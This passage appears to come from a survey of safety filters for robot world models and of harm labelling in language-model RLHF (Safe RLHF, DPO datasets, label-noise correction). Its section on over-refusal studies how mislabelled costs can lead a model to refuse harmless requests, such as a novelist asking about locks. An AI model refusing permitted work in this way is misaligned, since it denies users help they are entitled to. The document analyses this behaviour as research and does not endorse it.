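Suppose 100 safe transitions are spread across three cells. The first cell contains 50 safe transitions and no unsafe ones, the second contains 40 safe and 1 unsafe, and the third contains 10 safe and 20 unsafe. A filter that makes one decision per cell must block the second and third cells to stop every unsafe transition, so it also blocks 50 safe ones. The overlap is therefore 50%. By the same count, any such filter that stops every unsafe transition must block at least the share of safe transitions given by the overlap.

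The researchers compared three designs in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball past a block to a goal, and the block's position varies. They counted an action as a hazard if it made the ball hit the block or a wall, even if the collision came only while the ball was braking afterwards. The filters used a trained classifier instead of cells, with a threshold calibrated to accept about 2% of hazards.

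| Where the safety labels enter | Overlap | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier added to a finished world model | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| Training of the world model itself | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| A separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

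The separate encoder was clearly best. With its filter, the planner reached as many goals as with no filter, and the share of episodes that ended in contact fell from 48% to 7%. Adding the labels to the world model's training made little difference.

The first filter met its target for hazards overall but missed 15.3% of those caused by the block. To test whether the encoders kept the block's position, Mootz and colleagues created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, so that the same action was safe in one and hazardous in the other. The first filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. The filter with the separate encoder was right about both scenes in 86% of pairs.

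The overlap depends on the size of the cells into which latent states are grouped. With twice as many cells, it fell to 84–86% for the first design and 37% for the third, and the separate encoder still had the lowest value. The overlap also overstates how much a trained classifier must reject, because the classifier can distinguish between transitions within the same cell.

Missing information does not explain all of the difference in refusals. A filter that received the exact positions of the ball and the block still refused 25.9% of safe actions, more than the filter with the separate encoder. The separate encoder may also help by arranging the information in a form that a small classifier can use easily. The comparison covers one maze and one world model, and the first two designs had only one training run each.

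The training labels also left out contacts during the pushes, which the researchers included in the labels used for calibration and testing. Calibration can compensate for some of a classifier's errors by changing its threshold, but the same threshold applies everywhere, so changing it to catch a particular kind of failure that the classifier misses also blocks safe actions elsewhere.

### Imagined recoveries

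Even if the latent state contains everything relevant, the world model may predict the wrong future. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) describe a simulated car whose training data contained no trips into one dangerous area. When the model predicted the result of driving in, the car jumped to a safe place in the next predicted image. Reachability analysis would therefore find an escape that does not exist.

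Missing data can also cause false alarms. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a car's world model on data with no right turns, the filter labelled states unsafe if the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right.

The remedy that Seo and colleagues propose, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar situations as failures. Several networks predict the next latent state, and their disagreement u measures how unfamiliar the situation is. The new margin is

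min{ ℓ(z), κ (ε − u) }

where ε is the largest acceptable disagreement and κ is a positive scaling factor. With κ = 1 and ε = 1, a disagreement of 1.4 gives a margin of −0.4, even if the classifier's own score is +0.8. Reachability analysis then steers the robot away from unfamiliar situations as well as known failures.

They tested the method on 1,000 simulated attempts to pull the middle block from a stack of three.

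| Filter | Success without failure | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Ordinary latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Trained only on successful attempts, with unfamiliar states as failures | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The third filter was given no examples of failure, yet did about as well as the ordinary one. UNISafe combined labelled failures with the measure of unfamiliarity and had fewer failures than either filter, though it left more attempts unfinished.

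Conformal prediction sets ε using only familiar data, so the guarantee limits false alarms, in which the filter classifies a familiar situation as unfamiliar, but not misses. In a simulated driving task, raising ε by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states the filter recognised from 95% to 43%.

The networks can also agree on a wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on a car with normal grip, then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks' disagreement stayed below UNISafe's threshold until the car hit an obstacle, because they had all learned from the same data and made similar mistakes.

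Their method instead measures prediction error as the distance between each predicted latent state and the one inferred from the next image. The filter uses the lowest safety value within a ball around the next predicted state. The ball's radius starts at a fixed upper limit, then follows a percentile of past errors without exceeding that limit. *Adaptive conformal inference* sets the percentile. In the experiments, the method starts at the 80th percentile. It moves to the 84th if a new error exceeds that percentile and to the 79th otherwise.

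In the slippery area, the prediction error rose at once and the filter steered the car away in time. The researchers also ran 480 trials with a physical arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, the filter saved twice as many throws from failure as the next-best filter did. In simulated tests with a changed world model or late images, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but often because it kept intervening until the robot stalled.

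Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but the limit is weak with the settings used for the physical robot. Over a 100-step trajectory, it guarantees with 75% probability that the error exceeds the radius on no more than 62% of steps. The proof also assumes that new trajectories resemble the calibration data, which may not hold once the filter starts changing the robot's actions. They acknowledge that the method can adapt to errors only after observing them. It also would not help with the wax if the temperature rose unseen while the predicted and observed images matched.

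### Training on predicted costs

A latent safety filter corrects a policy while the robot is running. *SafeDojo* instead uses a world model during training, where the policy learns from predicted costs with a Lagrange multiplier. The world model generates video of what the robot's camera would record after a series of actions. A small network uses the current latent state and the planned actions to estimate the probability that the robot will touch an obstacle on each of the next eight steps. After the first eight steps, the current state is itself a prediction, so errors can build up.

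The cost network learned from trajectories that the simulator generated and labeled for contact. Each group of four tasks had 1,500 trajectories, half of them with collisions. The cost of an imagined trajectory is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, and the budget is 0.2.

The researchers checked the predictions on imagined trajectories based on held-out data. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.97, but AUC measures only the ranking. Halving every predicted probability would leave the AUC unchanged but halve the average cost, so the multiplier would allow more contact. During training, a policy may also move towards situations where the predictions are worse than on the test data.

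Counting contacts in the original simulator gives a more direct check. On one task, the trained policy had an average predicted cost of 0.101, about half the budget, but it touched an obstacle in 28% of test episodes. Although these figures measure different things, if every collision lasted at least 16 steps, the same cost calculated from true contacts would be at least 0.28, which is over budget. The paper notes that meeting the budget on predicted cost does not show that the policy meets the real constraint.

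The predictions did seem to improve the policy. On the same task, removing the cost network reduced the share of episodes completed without contact from 48% to 38%. The learner compares each trajectory's cost with its group's average, so a constant cost would cancel out, just as if there were no cost. Removing the network is therefore a more informative test than the one that replaced a vision-language model's confidence with a constant. But it covers only one task, and even with 100 episodes per version, a 10-point gap would be within the margin of error.

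Across all 16 tasks with the obstacle layouts used in training, *SafeDojo* completed 53.3% of episodes without contact, compared with 45.0% for SafeVLA. With new layouts, the two were almost equal, at 49.6% and 49.5%. On physical robots, the figures were 70% and 36% over 50 trials each, although none of the collisions in SafeDojo's training data came from a physical robot. Like the contact rules in other simulators, SafeDojo's labels do not record force or near misses.

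## Harm labels for training language models

A simulator or camera can record a robot's collision, but a language model's answer has to be read and judged for the harm it could do. Paid annotators usually do this, and increasingly other language models do too.

### A cost learned from two kinds of judgement

Developers usually train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce responses that score highly. Each preference combines judgments of helpfulness and harm, which conflict when, for example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separates the two and makes harm a constraint. In CMDP terms, the prompt is the starting state, one response is an episode, and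 reward and cost are both assigned at the end of the episode.

Annotators first mark each response safe or unsafe. A safe response must pose no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. They then compare responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harm. The helpfulness comparisons train the reward model, while the harm comparisons and the safe or unsafe marks train a cost model C. If w is the more harmful response in a pair and l the less harmful one, the loss is

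−log σ(C(w) − C(l)) − log σ(s_w C(w)) − log σ(s_l C(l))

where σ is again the logistic function and s is +1 for a response marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe. As in Li and colleagues' method, the comparison in the first term ranks the responses, and the marks in the other two fix zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe. Suppose annotators mark both responses unsafe. Scores of 4 and 1 give a loss of 0.38. Scores of 1 and −2 rank the pair equally well, but they put an unsafe response below zero, and the loss is 2.49.

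The language model then learns to maximise average reward while keeping average cost at or below a threshold, which was 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the others. The multiplier follows the rule

new λ = λ × exp(step size × λ × (mean cost − threshold))

With λ = 1, a step size of 0.04, a mean cost of −1 and a threshold of −3, λ rises to 1.08.

Over the three rounds, the share of responses that annotators marked harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people also rated the responses as more helpful. Dai and colleagues compared the moving multiplier with seven fixed weights on the harm penalty, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Moderate weights improved both, but less than the moving multiplier did.

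The researchers originally wanted every response to meet the cost limit, but they applied the limit to the average cost instead because the stricter version is hard to train. Averaging matters more here than it would if each cost were 0 or 1, because a very safe response has a negative cost that can offset the cost of a harmful one. For example, nine responses with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of 15 average −3, which meets the limit.

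### How far annotators agree about harm

*BeaverTails* (2023), the dataset whose annotation scheme Safe RLHF follows, reports that annotators agreed on 81.68% of the safe or unsafe labels but only 60.91% of the harm comparisons. Dai and colleagues measured 66.53% agreement on safety, and 61.65% when annotators gave one overall preference instead of judging harm and helpfulness separately. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement on comparisons.

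If every question has one right answer and annotators err independently at the same rate e, two of them agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². The BeaverTails figures then imply an error rate of about 10% for the marks and 27% for the comparisons. But some comparisons may have no right answer, because people can reasonably disagree about whether an insult is worse than bad medical advice.

Annotators disagree more when the examples include images. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, found that annotators focused on different parts of an image and reached different conclusions, so they added grades of severity to the labels. A detector trained on binary labels raised false alarms on 47% of safe examples and missed 7% of unsafe ones. With severity grades, the rates were 20% and 13%. Youden's index, which is 1 − a − b in the earlier analysis of noise, rose from 0.46 to 0.67, so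 the drop in false alarms outweighed the rise in misses.

Detectors can also disagree with annotators because the two use different definitions of harm. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) labelled 265,000 question-and-answer pairs using 19 harm categories and tested several detectors against the labels.

| Detector | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.2% | 95% |
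| Llama Guard | 5.5% | 41% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 10.7% | 13% |
| Detector trained on PKU-SafeRLHF | 7.7% | 6% |

OpenAI's filter covered five major categories, so many of its apparent misses may be responses it was never meant to catch. The last detector had an advantage because it was trained on labels from the same dataset.

### When "preferred" does not mean safe

Annotators can apply a definition consistently and still produce labels that mislead a particular learner. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) found this problem in two public datasets they wanted to use for direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a language model on pairs of responses, without a reward or cost model, by making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. To teach safety clearly, each pair should have a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected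 one.

Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged both responses in every pair. It judged the preferred response unsafe in 82.2% of 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the rejected response safe in 87.2% of 49,388 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. The other published percentages imply the following breakdown.

| Judgement of the pair | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred safe, rejected unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
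| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Preferred unsafe, rejected safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Only 0.3% of pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF are labelled the wrong way round, although Kumar and colleagues call the dataset's labels "effectively inverted". In most of the other pairs, the "preferred" response is the less harmful of two harmful ones. Safe RLHF can use such a pair because each response also has its own harm label, and these labels push both costs above zero. DPO uses only the preference, so it trains the model to favour one harmful response over another.

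In HH-RLHF, the preference label often measures something other than harm. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) describes a dataset with two parts, one in which annotators chose the more helpful response and one built from attempts to provoke harmful responses. When both responses are safe, the rejected one may only be less helpful. Pairs that rank an unsafe response above a safe one are more troubling, and they make up about 18% of the HH-RLHF pairs with exactly one safe response. In one, the user asks for a US senator's home address, and the preferred response agrees to help while the rejected one refuses.

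The filter makes mistakes too. On 200 responses from other tests, GPT-4o-mini agreed with human annotators 93% of the time, and 13 of its 14 errors were harmful responses that it labelled safe. If it made similar errors on the datasets, the 82.2% figure is too low and the 87.2% figure is too high. The filter's instructions covered only dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment, whereas PKU-SafeRLHF includes categories such as copyright and environmental damage.

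### Comparing two harmless answers

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (*Certifiable Safe RLHF*, 2025) object to harm comparisons for a different reason. An annotator comparing two harmless answers must still mark one as more harmful, and training then raises that answer's harm score. A prompt with k responses gives k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safe or unsafe labels, so they argue that the comparisons can outweigh the labels.

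Suppose a cost model initially gives five harmless responses a cost of zero. The least harmless one is compared with the other four, and each comparison pushes its cost up with a strength of 0.5 (the slope of the loss at zero). If its safe mark counts once, it pushes the cost down with a strength of only 0.5. The cost therefore rises above zero, and the model classifies a harmless response as unsafe.

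However, the published Safe RLHF loss includes both responses' harm labels in every comparison. The least harmless response then gets four downward pushes from its label, which at first cancel the four upward pushes from the comparisons. As the other responses' costs fall, the upward pushes weaken, and this response's cost falls below zero too. The objection therefore holds for a loss that counts each label once, but it does not show a flaw in the published loss.

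Whatever the cause, their measurements do show a serious problem with Safe RLHF's cost model. The researchers trained an alternative on 2,500 responses with binary labels and no comparisons, then applied both cost models to Safe RLHF's responses to 1,000 prompts. The binary model accepted 786, of which experts confirmed 714 as safe. Safe RLHF's cost model accepted only 94, of which 86 were safe, so it must have wrongly rejected at least 88% of the safe responses. In one case, a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, and Safe RLHF's cost model scored a response as unsafe even though it only said to call a locksmith or wait.

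It is unclear how much of this comes from the comparisons. Dai and colleagues measured 85.83% accuracy for a cost model on their own test data, so the change of prompts may have contributed. In a causal test, they also replaced their learned cost with the output of a safety classifier and retrained the language model, and harmlessness improved much less than with the combined cost.

People compared responses to 1,172 prompts and judged Pandit and colleagues' language model less harmful on 677 and Safe RLHF's less harmful on 455, with 40 ties. But Pandit and colleagues had also replaced the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when average cost exceeds the threshold, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of binary labels from that of the penalty.

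### How a false alarm can become a refusal

A language model can nearly always refuse, just as the delivery robot can stay at the depot. Refusing earns little reward for helpfulness but usually has a low cost. The invented scores below show what wrong labels can do when λ is 1, so the combined score is reward minus cost.

| Request and response | Reward | Correct cost | Combined score | Cost learned from wrong labels | Combined score |
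|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request, answer | 3 | −3 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Harmless request, refusal | 0 | −3 | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| Harmful request, answer | 4 | 4 | 0 | −2 | 6 |
| Harmful request, refusal | 0 | −4 | 4 | −4 | 4 |

With correct harm labels, the model learns to answer the harmless request and refuse the harmful one. Wrongly labeling the harmless answer as harmful makes refusal the better choice for the model, and failing to label the harmful answer as harmful makes compliance the better choice.

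The false alarm leads to refusal here only if the multiplier λ is above 0.6. The same λ applies to all prompts, so harmful answers about explosives can raise it enough to make the model refuse a novelist's question about locks. Over-refusal can therefore be a learned form of over-avoidance even if the labels about explosives are correct.

False alarms do not always make a model refuse harmless requests. XSTest, a benchmark of 450 prompts, contains harmful requests and 250 harmless ones with alarming words. According to human judges in Pandit and colleagues' study, the Safe RLHF language model correctly answered 221 of the harmless requests, even though Safe RLHF's cost model rejected most of its responses. One possible reason is that the cost model also gave high costs to refusals. In one example, it classified as unsafe a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical".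 If a false alarm raises the cost of answering and refusing equally, it gives the model no incentive to refuse.

Most other evidence about behaviour is correlational. Kumar and colleagues trained models on the filtered pairs with ordinary DPO. These models refused at most 1.6% of harmless XSTest requests on average, but gave harmful responses to 23.5% of prompts on three safety benchmarks. The researchers did not train a model on the unfiltered pairs for comparison, so these figures do not show what effect the filtering had.

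The models gave harmful responses 29.7% of the time in categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts, compared with 16.5% in other categories. A shortage of labels may explain the difference, but the categories also differ in difficulty. Prompts about child sexual abuse made up only 0.9% of the training data, yet the models gave no harmful responses to them.

Ji, Hong and colleagues trained three language models on a single overall preference, and again on separate preferences for helpfulness and harm. With separate preferences, the share of comparisons in which the trained model was less harmful than the original rose from 86.1% to 86.5%, from 88.6% to 94.0% and from 86.8% to 92.5%. Helpfulness improved too. However, the training method also changed from ordinary RLHF to Safe RLHF, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

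None of these studies tested directly whether false alarms lead to over-refusal, so the evidence for that link is mainly the calculation above. A direct test would relabel some harmless answers as unsafe, keep everything else the same, retrain the model and count its refusals.

### Correcting many labels with a few clean ones

Wang and colleagues' correction for noisy rewards uses the same error rates for every label. Annotators probably make more mistakes on borderline responses than on obvious ones, so *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates a false-alarm rate *a* and a miss rate *b* for each response.

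The noisy labels alone are not enough to estimate these rates, because each response has only one label and an "unsafe" label may be wrong. The method therefore needs a small set of clean labels, for example from experts. A network predicts a and b for each response in the noisy data, and that response's label is then corrected with Wang and colleagues' formula, (label − a) / (1 − a − b).

The method then matches noisy examples with clean ones that have similar text and labels. Training adjusts the predicted error rates to make the two sets match as closely as possible. The matching uses *optimal transport*, a way to measure how much one collection of points would have to move to become another.

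Suppose the network estimates a = 0.3 and b = 0.1 for a borderline response about locks. An "unsafe" label then counts as 1.17 and a "safe" label as −0.5. If the response is harmless, these values average to zero over many labels. For an obvious case with both rates at 0.02, the labels count as 1.02 and −0.02, so the correction barely changes them.

In a second stage, the reward model learns from all the noisy labels with a corrected loss. For a response labelled unsafe, the loss is

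((1 − a) × loss if unsafe − b × loss if safe) / (1 − a − b)

and for one labelled safe, the two roles swap. If the estimated rates are right, the average equals the loss on the true labels.

Pan and colleagues tested the method by treating PKU-SafeRLHF's severity labels as correct. They kept 5% of the labels clean and flipped some of the rest, with a probability that varied by response. They used the resulting reward models to train two language models with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each response with others to the same prompt. The table shows safety scores on three benchmarks, where higher is better. TrainRef is the strongest competing method.

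| Language model and benchmark | No correction | TrainRef | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HarmBench | 0.665 | 0.749 | 0.794 |
| Qwen3-8B, FFT | 0.287 | 0.443 | 0.515 |
| Qwen3-8B, DAN | 0.595 | 0.678 | 0.750 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, HarmBench | 0.522 | 0.667 | 0.696 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, FFT | 0.399 | 0.559 | 0.582 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, DAN | 0.463 | 0.540 | 0.575 |

This is a causal test of label correction because the researchers changed how the reward model learned from the noisy labels and then retrained the language models. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the uncorrected reward model explained 65.2% of the variation in the clean labels. Correcting with a single error rate raised this to 68.9%, while the full method, which estimates separate rates, raised it to 80.3%.

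The noise was simulated, though, and real annotators may make mistakes that are harder to predict. The comparison leaves out a model trained entirely on clean labels, so it does not show how much of the damage remained. The safety scores do not measure whether the models refused more harmless requests. The method also cannot correct a mistake that the clean labels share, as would happen if the experts also marked every answer about locks as unsafe.

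### What a high-confidence constraint covers

Safe RLHF estimates average cost from a limited number of responses, so a model may appear to meet the threshold by chance. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a final test to control this risk. They set some prompts aside and train on the rest with a stricter constraint, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost. The trained model then responds to the held-out prompts, and passes only if

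mean cost + t × standard deviation / √m ≤ threshold

where m is the number of test responses and t depends on the chosen confidence level. Otherwise, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". At 90% confidence and with a standard deviation of 5, the safety margin is about 0.65 for 100 responses and 0.10 for 4,000.

The algorithm returns a model with a true average cost above the threshold at most 10% of the time. This guarantee assumes that the average test cost is approximately normally distributed and that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. An attacker who invents a new kind of prompt violates the second assumption.

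The test bounds the sampling error in the cost model's average score, but does not account for errors in the labels behind that score. Suppose annotators mark a dangerous kind of medical advice as safe, and the cost model learns to give it a cost of −3. Testing more responses makes the estimate of −3 more precise, but the advice remains just as dangerous. The guarantee in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* has the same problem, because it limits how far the cost model's average score can exceed its threshold.

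In Chittepu and colleagues' method, even the threshold has no clear meaning, because the cost model learns only from comparisons, not from safe or unsafe labels. Its predicted preferences depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would leave them unchanged. But that could raise the average score from −3 to 2, and the same language model would then fail a test with a threshold of zero.

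In 30 trials, the algorithm never returned a model that exceeded the threshold on a large held-out dataset. This is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%, just within the 10% limit. The cost model also supplied the scores for this check. GPT-4, a more independent judge, compared responses to 100 prompts and rated the new method's less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%. This suggests that the new method improves behaviour, but it does not test the guarantee.

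*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a later method, RAD, that constrains the distribution of learned costs instead of only their average. This constraint could prevent very safe responses from offsetting harmful ones.

People would have to check the finished model's responses without relying on the cost model to put an upper limit on the rate of actual harm. If they found no harm in 300 randomly chosen responses, that would put the rate below about 1%, as with the 300 shielded trips without a block. This limit would hold only for the same kinds of prompts and by those experts' definition of harm.
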